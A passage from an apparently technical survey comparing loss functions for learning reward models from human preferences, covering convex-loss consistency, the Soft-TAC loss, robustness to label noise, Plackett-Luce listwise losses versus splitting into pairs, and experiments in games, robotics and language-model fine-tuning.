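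Training on complete rankings also fails to recover the majority order in the earlier example. If the divided raters submit full rankings and training minimizes the Plackett-Luce loss, the scores are 0 for a, 0.95 for b and −0.28 for c, so answer b again comes first.

*On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility*, by Calauzènes and Usunier, later showed that a target has a consistent convex loss if and only if each label can be converted into item values such that sorting items by their average value is always optimal. In that case, ordinary regression on those values is also consistent. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares positions in two rankings, meets this condition. With complete rankings, the best order by this measure sorts items by average position, which is the Borda order, so plain regression can find it. The number of contradicted preferences does not meet the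 condition, so no convex loss, pairwise or listwise, can always find the order with the fewest contradictions.

Non-convex losses can be consistent for that target. Calauzènes and Usunier construct one by adding random noise to the scores and averaging the target over the resulting rankings. But they prove that any bounded loss of this kind that changes smoothly with the scores has poor local minima for a non-negligible share of label distributions, so training may stop at a bad ranking. For some data, the best scores also have to jump even though raters' preferences change gradually from one prompt to the next. A smooth reward function can approximate such a jump only by becoming very steep.

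## Soft-TAC, a pairwise loss that counts misordered pairs

When labels are noisy, the logistic loss follows average win rates, which can conflict with the majority order. Muslimani and colleagues propose Soft-TAC, a non-convex pairwise loss that instead approximates the number of pairs that a reward orders differently from their labels. It is a smooth version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which measures how well a reward matches a person's preferences.

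### Scoring a reward against human preferences

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* defines TAC as Kendall's tau-b between the human preferences and the order that the reward induces:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of compared pairs that have the same order under the reward and the person's preferences, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only under the person's preferences. The score can be computed without a true reward.

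The paper's example is a car that gets a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble that ends safely 90% of the time and in a crash 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The four options form six pairs and the reward misorders one, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

In the paper's user study, eleven practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards. They picked the one that trained the better agent 93% of the time when they could see TAC and 65% of the time when they couldn't. In Muslimani and colleagues' later lunar lander study, participants tuned the reward's weights to match an expert's preferences. Six participants saw the TAC of their current weights, and five saw only the returns. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time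 with TAC and 20% without it (p = 0.04). Participants with TAC also reported a lower workload, but they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

Individual results varied widely around the group averages. Four of the five participants without TAC produced agents that never landed on the pad, and the fifth produced one that almost always did. TAC also predicted individual results poorly. One set of weights with a TAC of 0.68 never succeeded, while another with 0.62 always did.

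A TAC score from few labels can also be unreliable. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used up to 400 preferences about a racing game to test whether TAC predicts which rewards will train the preferred agents. TAC predicted this reliably only above a certain number of preferences. In another test on the game, Muslimani and colleagues found that the average TAC was about the same for random subsets of 25 to 100 labels, but scores varied more among the smaller subsets. The results are compatible because any one small sample can be far from the average.

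### Replacing the count with a curve

TAC jumps when a pair changes order and is otherwise flat, so gradient descent cannot maximize it. Soft-TAC replaces the jump with the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Zheng, Zhang and Huang's *DiffKendall* (2023) had already smoothed Kendall's tau this way to compare image features. With y = 1 if the rater chose A and y = −1 if the rater chose B, the loss is

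L = 1 − average of y · tanh(α(G(A) − G(B))),

where α is a positive number that sets the sharpness of the curve.

As before, let d be the learned return of the preferred trajectory minus that of the other one. The loss on one pair is then

1 − tanh(αd) = 2 / (1 + e^(2αd)),

which lies between 0 and 2. At α = 1/2, this is twice the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice that the rater did not make. The logistic loss, by contrast, grows without limit as a wrong prediction becomes more confident.

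The table compares the two losses at α = 1. A pair's pull is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to d, which determines how strongly the pair affects training. The pull is 1/(1 + e^d) for the logistic loss and α/cosh²(αd) for Soft-TAC.

| Gap d | Logistic loss | Logistic pull | Soft-TAC loss | Soft-TAC pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.01 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.0002 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 1.76 | 0.42 |
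| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

Badly misordered pairs produce the largest gradients under the logistic loss but almost none under Soft-TAC, where the pairs closest to a tie produce the largest. Muslimani and colleagues regard the small gradient on badly misordered pairs as an advantage, because a label that strongly contradicts the model may be a mistake or may depend on something the reward cannot represent. But if the label is correct and the model is wrong, Soft-TAC barely corrects the error.

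They illustrate the advantage with five items, whose single feature takes the values 0 to 4, and a reward with one weight. Four labels correctly prefer the higher of two neighbours, and a fifth wrongly prefers the item at 2 to the item at 4. With Soft-TAC, the weight rises to about 2.3 and the wrong label's pull on it falls to 0.0006. With the logistic loss, the wrong label keeps a pull of about 1.5, and the weight cannot settle above about 0.53. But any positive weight ranks all five items correctly, so in this example the two losses produce rewards that differ only in scale.

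### A complete and minimal solution set

Muslimani and colleagues prove two theorems about Soft-TAC. The first assumes that every label is correct and that the reward class contains at least one reward that agrees with all of them. As α tends to infinity, the rewards that minimize the loss are exactly those that agree with every label, so the loss is complete and minimal in this limit. Kharyal and colleagues apply the same standard to R4, a loss for learning from ratings.

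In the limit, a correctly ordered pair has a loss of 0 and a misordered pair a loss of 2. A tied pair has a loss of 1 at any sharpness. The total is therefore zero only if every pair is in the right order.

The theorem covers only the compared pairs, but if these include all neighbours in the true order, agreeing with every label reproduces the whole order. A loss summed over pairs can therefore guarantee the full order without using ranked lists. The logistic loss lacks this guarantee because its value still varies among rewards that order every pair correctly.

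Soft-TAC can't be trained at infinite sharpness because the loss is flat except at ties. At any finite sharpness, the loss, like the logistic loss, falls towards zero as a correct reward is scaled up but never reaches it. The summed loss is still an upper limit on the number of tied or misordered pairs, because each such pair adds at least 1. A sum below 1 therefore guarantees that the order is correct.

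If the scale of the reward is limited, minimizing Soft-TAC can also give a wrong order. In the earlier example with only two possible rewards, A, B and C have returns of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 under the first and 4, 0 and 0.1 under the second. At a sharpness of 1, the summed Soft-TAC loss is 2.60 for the first reward and 1.10 for the second, so minimizing it gives the wrong order, as minimizing the logistic loss does. Above a sharpness of about 4.6, minimizing Soft-TAC gives the right order.

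Multiplying all returns by a number has the same effect as multiplying the sharpness α by that number, so α matters only relative to the scale of the returns. In the earlier three-trajectory example with linear weights, the logistic loss needed a norm of about 7.5 to put *a* and *b* in the right order. Soft-TAC needs about 4.5 at a sharpness of 1. At a sharpness of 1/2, where both losses use the same predicted probabilities, it needs 9.1. So with clean labels, Soft-TAC's advantage in this example comes from the higher sharpness.

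### Label noise below one half

The second theorem allows raters to make mistakes at a different rate on each pair, as long as every rate is below one half. It relies on a symmetry that the logistic loss lacks, which is that a pair's losses under the two possible labels always add up to 2. If ℓ is the loss under the correct label and raters choose wrongly with probability η, the expected loss is

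(1 − η)ℓ + η(2 − ℓ) = 2η + (1 − 2η)ℓ.

Noise therefore multiplies the pair's loss by 1 − 2η and adds a constant, which doesn't affect training. If η is the same for every pair, all the losses shrink by the same factor, so the best reward stays the same at any sharpness.

If the noise rate η varies across pairs, some pairs count for more than others, and the best reward can change. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) proves that the reward that is best on clean labels remains the best if its loss on them is zero, because reweighting the pairs cannot bring any reward's loss below zero. Soft-TAC meets this condition only in the limit of infinite sharpness, and only if some reward in the class orders every pair correctly. The theorem also concerns the expected loss, which in effect assumes unlimited labels.

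#### The example with rates of 51%, 51% and 99%

In the earlier example, raters prefer *a* to *b* 51% of the time, *a* to *c* 51% of the time and *b* to *c* 99% of the time. If the true order is *a*, *b*, *c*, the error rates are 49%, 49% and 1%, all below one half, and the pairs have weights of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.98. In the sharp limit, the summed loss is 1.98 for the order *a*, *b*, *c* and 2.02 for *b*, *a*, *c*, so Soft-TAC recovers the majority order, unlike the logistic loss.

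This happens because the logistic loss for each pair is lowest at a particular score gap. For these rates, the gaps are log(0.51/0.49) = 0.04 for the first two pairs and log 99 = 4.6 for the third. No three scores have these gaps, because the gap between *a* and *c* must equal the sum of the other two. The sharp loss requires only that all three gaps be positive, which many sets of scores satisfy.

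At a sharpness of 1, with scores confined to the range from 0 to 1, the best scores are instead 1 for both *a* and *b* and 0 for *c*. Lowering *b* would separate it from *a*, but it would also narrow the gap between *b* and *c*, which counts 49 times as much. The tie between *a* and *b* breaks only when the sharpness exceeds about 2.63. The best score for *b* is 0.89 at a sharpness of 3, 0.70 at 5 and 0.60 at 10, with *a* still at 1 and *c* at 0.

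A finite sharpness is also enough in a more general setting. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014) prove this in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* for the sigmoid loss with parameter β, which is half the Soft-TAC loss when β = 2α. If some function in the class predicts every clean label correctly, then above some finite β, label noise does no harm even if its rate varies between examples, as long as the rate stays below one half. The required β depends on the problem, and they suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which tests several values on held-out data.

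If the sharpness is too low, only a weaker bound applies. The reward learned from noisy labels then has a loss on clean labels of at most ρ/(1 − 2η), where ρ is the lowest loss possible on clean labels and η is the highest error rate on any pair. With errors of up to 40%, the bound is five times ρ. In the example with a sharpness of 1, ρ is 0.44 per pair and the bound is 22, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 2.

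Symmetry alone doesn't make a loss recover the majority order. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists several symmetric losses, including the linear loss 1 − d, which ranks trajectories by net wins and so puts b first in the example. The paper also proves that a broad family of losses, including the logistic and linear ones, preserves the true order when the majority is right on every pair. The proof assumes that a single reward function can minimize the expected loss on every pair at once. This assumption fails for the logistic loss in the example, because no set of scores has the three gaps it requires.

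Even a sharp Soft-TAC loss favors the majority preference in its labels, so it produces the wrong ordering when too few labels or a shared bias make that majority wrong.

### The cost of sharpness

A sharper loss makes training harder. For a pair whose scores are misordered by 1, the gradient has magnitude 0.42 at a sharpness of 1 but only about 0.00000008 at a sharpness of 10. The scores of pairs that start out badly misordered therefore hardly change, even if the labels are correct. Lower sharpness avoids this problem but weakens the guarantees.

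The loss is also non-convex, so training can stop at a poor solution. Suppose a reward is a single feature multiplied by a weight, w. The preferred trajectory's feature value is 1 higher than the other's in three pairs and 5 lower in two pairs, so any positive w orders three of the five pairs correctly. But if gradient descent starts at w = 0, the two pairs with larger differences contribute more to the gradient, and w becomes negative. At a sharpness of 1, w stops at about −0.25, where only two pairs are in the right order and the average loss is 0.808. If training starts at w = 1 instead, w keeps increasing and the average loss falls towards 0.8.

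A convex replacement would avoid this, but no convex loss on one score per item can always find the order with the fewest contradictions. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) shows more generally that, for a convex loss to always find that order, a model must output at least r(r − 1)/2 − 2 numbers for r items, however those numbers are converted into a ranking. For a hundred trajectories, that is 4,948 numbers, almost one for every pair.

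### Tests with deliberately flipped labels

Nishimori and colleagues tested the sigmoid loss with controlled amounts of noise. They trained a network to score images of handwritten digits using 10,000 comparisons in which the larger digit was more likely to win. They flipped some of the labels at random and measured how often the network gave the larger digit the higher score.

| Labels flipped | Logistic loss | Sigmoid loss |
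|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 91.2% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 85.6% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 68.8% |

Flipping labels at random at a single rate doesn't necessarily change the order that the logistic loss learns from unlimited, balanced data. The logistic loss probably became less accurate here because the network memorized wrong labels over a hundred passes through a limited dataset. The sigmoid loss encourages less of this memorization because a label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction produces only a small gradient.

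With language models, the differences were smaller. Nishimori and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons, a judge model rated the trained model's answers above reference answers 63.3% of the time with the sigmoid loss and 60.3% with the logistic loss. With 40% of the labels flipped, the rates were 60.7% and 55.5%.

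### Lunar Lander, Reacher and Hopper

Muslimani and colleagues compared Soft-TAC with the logistic loss in four environments, using the same kind of reward model for both. They kept the sharpness at 1, so their experiments don't test the limit described in the theorems. They used one-sided significance tests, which check for a difference only in the expected direction.

For Lunar Lander, one of the researchers labelled 148 pairs of video clips. The researchers used these labels to train ten linear reward models with each loss, then trained agents on the resulting rewards. For Reacher, a simulated arm that reaches for a target, and Hopper, a one-legged robot, the reward models were neural networks. Their labels came from trajectory ratings collected by Kharyal and colleagues, from seven people for Reacher and six for Hopper. The researchers turned each person's ratings into thousands of pairs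 and trained a separate set of reward models on them.

| Environment and measure | Soft-TAC | Logistic loss | Environment's own reward | p, Soft-TAC against logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% | 0.29 |
| Reacher, final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 | 0.055 |
| Hopper, final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 | 0.40 |

None of these differences is significant at the 5% level. Reacher comes closest, with Soft-TAC ahead for six of the seven raters, but one rater accounts for more than half of the average gain. In Hopper, Soft-TAC was ahead for three of the six raters. In Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC also produced more safe landings outside the pad (14% compared with none), but this wasn't significant either (p = 0.08). The Soft-TAC rewards did train significantly better landers than the weights that participants had tuned without seeing TAC (p = 0.04).

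In Lunar Lander, the rewards learned with Soft-TAC and the logistic loss agreed with the labels almost equally well. Their average TACs were 0.84 and 0.83, a difference of less than one pair in 148. The environment's own reward scored only 0.62, although agents trained on it always landed on the pad.

### Gran Turismo 7

The clearest differences came from Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator. The first task is to finish a lap as fast as possible with no other cars on the track. Muslimani and colleagues sampled 1,429 pairs from 56 recorded drives and labelled them automatically by lap time. Training adjusted only the reward's weight on progress along the track. For each loss, they learned six rewards, trained an agent on each and tested the agents with 552 cars.

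| Reward | Progress weight | Lap time | Cars that failed to finish a lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | about 7.0 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |
| Logistic loss | about 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |

Soft-TAC was significantly better than the logistic loss on both outcomes (p = 0.003) and also beat the default reward. Muslimani and colleagues attribute the result to pairs that the reward misordered. Under the logistic loss, the gradients from these pairs were large enough to cancel those from the other pairs, so the weight stopped at about 0.5. Under Soft-TAC, the gradients from the misordered pairs shrank, and the weight continued to rise.

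The two rewards nevertheless order the labelled drives almost identically. TAC is 0.97 for Soft-TAC and 0.965 for the logistic loss, a difference of about four correct pairs out of 1,429. The faster laps therefore probably come mainly from progress counting for more relative to the fixed parts of the reward, and little from a better ranking of the labelled drives. Setting the weight to 7 by hand might achieve the same, but the experiment did not test this.

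The second task was to learn aggressive and timid driving styles from 118 labelled pairs of races by adjusting the weights on overtaking and collisions. The aggressive Soft-TAC agents left the track 7.9 times on average, compared with 3.9 for agents trained with the logistic loss (p = 0.002), but the two groups didn't differ significantly in collisions, overtaking attempts or final position. The timid Soft-TAC agents had fewer collisions than the timid logistic agents (1.0 compared with 2.5) and tried to overtake less often, but none of the differences between the timid groups was significant (p between 0.052 and 0.086).

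The timid rewards misordered more labelled pairs than they ordered correctly, with TAC scores of about −0.27 for Soft-TAC and −0.32 for the logistic loss. The Soft-TAC agents still drove significantly more cautiously than agents trained on the default reward. The learned rewards changed both default weights, removing the credit for overtaking and raising the collision penalty from 0.5 to about 2.4, and together these changes made the agents more cautious.

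## Losses computed on a whole ranked list

Soft-TAC changes the shape of the pairwise loss but still scores each pair separately. A listwise loss instead treats a ranking of three or more trajectories as one observation. The most common listwise loss in reward learning comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which is based on work by Duncan Luce (1959) and Robin Plackett (1975).

### The probability of a ranking

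The model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best trajectory, then the best of the rest, and continues until only one is left. At each stage, the chance of picking a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return.

Suppose a learned reward gives A, B and C returns of 2, 1 and 0, and a rater ranks them in that order. The probability of picking A from all three is e²/(e² + e + 1), or about 0.665. The probability of then picking B over C is e/(e + 1), or about 0.731, and C is then certain to be last. The whole ranking therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.486, and its loss is −log 0.486, or about 0.72.

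For K trajectories with learned returns G₁ to G_K, numbered from the rater's best to the rater's worst, the loss is

L = Σ log[ (exp G_i + exp G_{i+1} + … + exp G_K) / exp G_i ],

summed over i from 1 to K − 1. With two trajectories this is the logistic loss. Splitting the ranking of A, B and C into three pairs and adding up their logistic losses gives 0.31 + 0.13 + 0.31, or 0.75. For any list of three or more, the listwise loss is lower than this sum.

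The log 2 threshold for the summed pairwise loss also applies to the listwise loss. If some trajectory has a learned return at least as high as one that the rater ranked above it, the fraction for the higher-ranked one is at least 2, so that stage alone adds log 2 or more. A listwise loss below log 2 therefore guarantees that the learned returns put the list in the rater's order. Like the logistic loss, the listwise loss approaches zero as a correct reward is scaled up but never reaches it, so it is not complete either.

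### What "listwise" was meant to repair in web search

Listwise losses became popular in research on web search, where a program learns to score documents for a query and sorts them by score. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, objected that pairwise methods ignore that the task is to predict a list.

A survey by Liu (2009) describes two problems with pairwise losses. First, long lists dominate the loss. A query with 10 documents has up to 45 pairs and a query with 100 has up to 4,950, so ten times as many documents can get 110 times as much weight. Second, the loss ignores position. Swapping the first two results can increase the loss by the same amount as swapping the last two, although mistakes at the top matter more to a search engine's users.

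Dividing each query's loss by its number of pairs solves the first problem and keeps the loss pairwise. Liu reports that this improved rankings significantly. The same correction applies to reward learning when raters rank lists of different lengths.

Cao and colleagues proposed ListNet, a listwise method that converts both the true relevance scores and the learned scores into Plackett-Luce probabilities for every possible ranking, then trains the model to make the two sets of probabilities match. Ten documents have 3,628,800 possible rankings, so the full calculation is impractical for all but short lists. A common shortcut compares only each document's probability of ranking first. The listwise loss that Choi and colleagues tested with LiRE, their method for building ranked lists, works in much the same way.

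*Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008) avoids the long calculation by using ListMLE, the Plackett-Luce loss above. ListMLE requires only the probability of the correct ranking.

Xia and colleagues also point out that ListNet can penalise a correct ranking if its scores are too far apart. Suppose two trajectories have target scores of 1 and 0, so that ListNet's loss is lowest when the learned gap is also 1. A correct order with a gap of 3 raises the loss 0.27 above that minimum, while a wrong order with a gap of 0.5 raises it only 0.26. ListNet also needs target scores, so someone has to invent them if raters supply only an order.

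In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, each list had 15 items, and there were 100 lists for training. ListMLE ranked 92% of new lists perfectly, while ListNet did so for between 77% and 92%, depending on the formula that turned ranks into target scores. These tests compared listwise methods only with each other, so they don't show that training on lists works better than training on pairs.

ListMLE does depend on position, but it penalizes mistakes at the top less than mistakes lower down, which is the opposite of what web search needs. In the example with learned returns of 2, 1 and 0, exchanging the returns of A and B raises the listwise loss by 0.81, while exchanging those of B and C raises it by 1.00. The summed pairwise loss rises by 1.00 in both cases. The first exchange raises the ListMLE loss less because C still competes with B for second place, and B's higher return reduces that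 part of the loss. The top of the ranking also matters most for an agent that seeks the highest return.

### Why both losses lead to the same scores

If raters follow the Plackett-Luce model, every pair in their rankings follows the Bradley-Terry model. Write a, b and c for the exponentials of the three true returns. B ranks above C if B comes first, or if A comes first and B wins the second choice. The probability is

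b/(a + b + c) + a/(a + b + c) × b/(b + c) = b/(b + c),

which is the Bradley-Terry formula for B and C alone. The return of A has cancelled out.

The same cancellation works for lists of any length, because the relative chances of picking B or C at any stage don't depend on what else is available. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) uses it to justify splitting rankings into pairs. Each pair has the right win rate, so with unlimited lists the summed pairwise loss is lowest at the true scores, up to a constant. The listwise loss has the same minimum.

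This argument assumes that raters follow the model and that the learner uses every pair in each list, or at least chooses pairs without looking at the result. If a learner kept only the pairs of neighbours in each ranking, their win rates would no longer follow the Bradley-Terry formula. For example, suppose A, B and C have true returns of 2, 1 and 0. A and C are neighbours in four of the six possible rankings (ACB, BAC, CAB and BCA). A beats C 81% of the time in those four, compared with 88% over all rankings.

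### What splitting a list costs

The listwise and pairwise losses differ in how quickly their estimates approach the true scores. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that both estimates converge when the reward is linear and raters follow the Plackett-Luce model. They also show that the listwise estimate is asymptotically more efficient, meaning its errors have a smaller variance once there are many lists.

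Splitting a ranked list into pairs is less efficient because the outcomes of pairs from the same list are not independent. If three trajectories are equally good, each pair is equally likely to go either way. Three independent comparisons would form a cycle a quarter of the time, but a ranking never contains a cycle. The pairwise loss still treats the outcomes as independent, so a trajectory that happens to come first in a list of three counts as having won two separate comparisons. Under the Plackett-Luce model, it counts as having won a single choice among three.

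If all scores start equal, the first training step on the summed pairwise loss moves the scores of the first, second and third items in proportion to 1, 0 and −1, while the listwise loss moves them in proportion to 2/3, 1/6 and −5/6. The listwise loss moves the last item's score more than the first item's because the last item was passed over in two choices. If the model behind the listwise loss is right, its weights use the information in the ranking as well as possible.

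But the loss of efficiency is small for short lists. The next table gives the variances for trajectories with equal true returns, each with its own adjustable score. The third column shows how many separate comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, would provide as much information as one list.

| List length | Pairs in the list | Equivalent separate comparisons | Extra lists needed after splitting |
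|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 | 9% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 14% |

When true returns are equal, splitting each ranked list into pairs requires at most a third more lists to estimate the gaps between returns as well as a whole-list loss does, however long the lists are. When returns are unequal, the increase varies from pair to pair. For true returns of 2, 1 and 0, splitting requires less than 1% more lists to estimate the gap between the best two equally well, but about 9% more for the gap between the worst two.

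Zhu and colleagues ran simulations with between 10 and 500 lists of four or nine items, with three features per item. The error of both estimates shrank as the number of lists grew. The listwise estimate had the smaller error, and the gap was larger with nine items.

For a limited number of lists, however, Zhu and colleagues' proofs make splitting the lists look better. The error bound for the listwise estimate grows with the square of the list length, while the bound after splitting doesn't grow. They think the difference is probably due to their loose analysis of the listwise estimate.

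Most of the benefit of lists therefore comes from collecting them, whichever loss the developer uses. *PAC Battling Bandits* reaches a similar conclusion for a learner that chooses which items to compare. When the learner sees the top m items of each ranking instead of only the winner, it needs about 1/m as many queries, and the algorithm that achieves this splits the rankings into pairs.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) warns that the advantage of long lists may be partly an artefact of the model. One of its methods puts many copies of two items, A and B, in one list. Under the Plackett-Luce model, each copy of A is compared independently with a copy of B, so one ranking provides many separate comparisons. A person who prefers A would more plausibly rank every copy of A above every copy of B, which provides no more information than a single comparison. Trajectories that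 differ only slightly could cause a milder form of this problem.

### When a listwise loss gives the wrong order

Minimizing the listwise loss can also produce the wrong order from correct labels when the scale is limited. In the earlier three-trajectory example, the reward is linear and the true order is *c*, *b*, *a*. With the norm of the weights held to 1, the weights (1, 0) put *b* below *a* and have a listwise loss of about 1.32. The loss is about 1.52 at the edge of the region where the order is correct, so the wrong order again has the lower loss.

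Raising the limit on the norm corrects the order at about 7.45 for the listwise loss and 7.53 for the pairwise loss, so using whole lists makes almost no difference to this failure.

Limits on the returns themselves have a different effect. In the earlier example of four trajectories with returns between 0 and 1, the pairwise loss tied both the best two and the worst two. The listwise loss is lowest when the returns are 1, 1, 0.28 and 0, which separates the worst two but still ties the best two.

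The listwise loss can also get an order wrong that the pairwise loss recovers. Suppose 52% of raters rank three trajectories *a*, *b*, *c*, and 48% rank them *c*, *b*, *a*. The majority order, the Borda order and the most common ranking are all *a*, *b*, *c*. Splitting the lists into pairs and minimizing the logistic loss also gives this order. But the listwise loss is lowest at scores of 0.14 for *a*, 0.41 for *b* and 0 for *c*, which ranks *b* first.

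The Plackett-Luce loss favours *b* because *a* comes last in 48% of the lists and *b* never does. The loss penalises a last place more than it rewards a first place, so it favours a trajectory that everyone ranks in the middle. The resulting order may be a reasonable compromise for a divided group, but it differs from the majority's order.

This result is compatible with a theorem by Xia and colleagues that ListMLE is consistent, meaning it finds the most probable ranking given unlimited data. The theorem assumes that if two items are neighbours in the most probable ranking, any list that has them in the same order becomes less probable when they are swapped. The example violates this assumption because nobody reports *c*, *a*, *b*, but 48% report *c*, *b*, *a*.

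### Rankings from people with different preferences

Lists have a clearer advantage when the data come from several groups of people and the aim is to learn a reward for each group. In this setting, called a mixture, the labels don't show which group each rater belongs to. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a short proof that pairwise labels can fail completely at this. Suppose half the people have a linear reward with weights β and the other half have weights −β. On every pair, the second group's preference rate is the reverse of the first's, so the combined rate is 50%, just as it would be if nobody had a preference.

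Rankings can distinguish these populations. In the next table, half of the divided population assigns returns of 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C, and the other half assigns 0, 1 and 2. Everyone ranks the trajectories according to the Plackett-Luce model.

| Observation | Divided population | Indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on each pair | 50% | 50% |
| B picked as the best of three | 24% | 33% |
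| B ranked in the middle | 51% | 33% |

If a developer splits the lists into pairs without recording which pairs came from the same list, this information disappears. Here splitting reduces efficiency by far more than a few per cent. Pairs from one identified rater would preserve some of the information, because someone who prefers A to B is more likely to prefer B to C.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that people who have no strict preference but must choose anyway can produce the same anonymous pairwise labels as people who firmly disagree. No estimator can tell the two cases apart from these labels, but letting raters abstain provides some of the missing information.

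#### How long the lists have to be

Chidambaram and colleagues show that if each person in an unlimited population chooses once from three options, those choices are enough to identify the distribution of weights across the population. The result holds for linear rewards when the options' features vary enough.

The requirements are stricter when the set of items is fixed and each item has its own score. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that rankings of at most 2k − 1 items cannot always identify k groups. For two groups, four items are enough. Another theorem in the paper guarantees that, except in rare special cases, six items can identify two groups and eight items can identify up to six.

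*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) shows that partial rankings consisting of each rater's favourite item and pairwise comparisons aren't always enough to identify two groups of raters.

However, *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete failure with pairs is rare for two Bradley-Terry groups. One exception is two equally large groups with opposite preferences, and cases near an exception are also difficult in practice. If the groups in the table make up 51% and 49% of the population, A beats B 50.5% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from 50% without tens of thousands of labels.

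#### Learning two rewards from rankings of six

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to robots. In one task, a robot arm places a banana on one of three shelves. The usual fruit shelf is full, another is for cooked meals, and the third is for toys but has plenty of space. People reasonably disagree about where the banana should go, so a single reward fitted to their combined answers may not match anyone's preferences.

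The method fits several linear rewards at once and estimates the share of the answers that comes from each. In a simulation with 100 pairs of artificial raters, each pair ranked 15 sets of six trajectories, and the method received the rankings without the raters' identities. The error of a model with two rewards fell as rankings were added. The median error of a model with one reward stayed roughly constant, but its average error grew, mainly because of pairs in which the two raters had very different preferences.

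Myers and colleagues also tested the method on people. In the lunar lander study, 24 participants ranked trajectories under one of two instructions, to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The instruction changed at random between rankings, and the learner had no access to it. When the learner chose the most informative sets of six trajectories, it predicted new answers as well after 9 or 10 rankings as it did after 15 rankings of randomly chosen sets. The study compared ways of choosing sets, so it doesn't measure how much worse pairs would have been.

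A developer has to give the method the number of groups in advance, but can try several. Once the method has found the groups, the developer can average their rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) confirms, that this average cannot be recovered from anonymous pairs. But each group's scores are measured relative to the randomness in its own choices, so the average is meaningful only if a one-point difference means the same in every group.

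### Comparisons on robots

*HALO* (2025) uses the Plackett-Luce loss to learn a reward for robot navigation from rankings of the robot's possible actions. It argues for ranked lists on the grounds that a pairwise method has to compare every pair of actions at each moment. Five speeds and five turning rates, for example, give 25 actions and 300 pairs. But a program can derive all 300 preferences from the same ranking and needs only 25 scores to calculate either loss, so the saving may be small when a ranking is already available.

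*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared the two losses on the same kind of lists. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, replaced human raters and ranked images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. A reward model learned from these rankings while the arm trained on the model's rewards. One version used the Plackett-Luce loss, and the other split each list into all its pairs and used the logistic loss.

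After a warm-up period, each run collected four lists in each of 182 rounds, or 728 lists. A third version received 728 separate pairs. Katkuri and colleagues repeated every run with five random seeds and tested each trained policy on 20 attempts. An oracle baseline shows what the arm could achieve without the vision-language model's judgements.

| Feedback and loss | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
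|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of 3, Plackett-Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Lists of 3, split | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Lists of 4, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Lists of 4, split | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Lists of 5, Plackett-Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Lists of 5, split | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Separate pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Split lists did better in six of the nine direct comparisons and averaged a 54% success rate, compared with 52% for the Plackett-Luce loss. The largest difference favored the Plackett-Luce loss, on the button task with lists of five (p = 0.045, or 0.405 after correcting for the number of tests). Katkuri and colleagues take this result as cautious evidence for keeping the full list, but it could easily be chance, since split lists of three and four did better on the same task.

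The experiment could not have detected a small advantage because its standard errors reached 22 percentage points. Theory predicts only a small advantage when trajectories are similar in quality, since splitting lists of three to five then wastes less than a tenth of the data. This prediction assumes that the vision-language model's mistakes follow the Plackett-Luce model, which nobody has established.

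Lists of five supplied 7,280 labelled pairs, ten times as many as the pairwise version, but did no better. They averaged 54% with the Plackett-Luce loss and 48% when split into pairs, compared with 55% for the pairwise version. Ranking five similar images may be harder for the vision-language model than choosing between two. On the door and button tasks, every version fell far short of the oracle, so the quality of the judgements or the reward model probably mattered more than the choice of loss.

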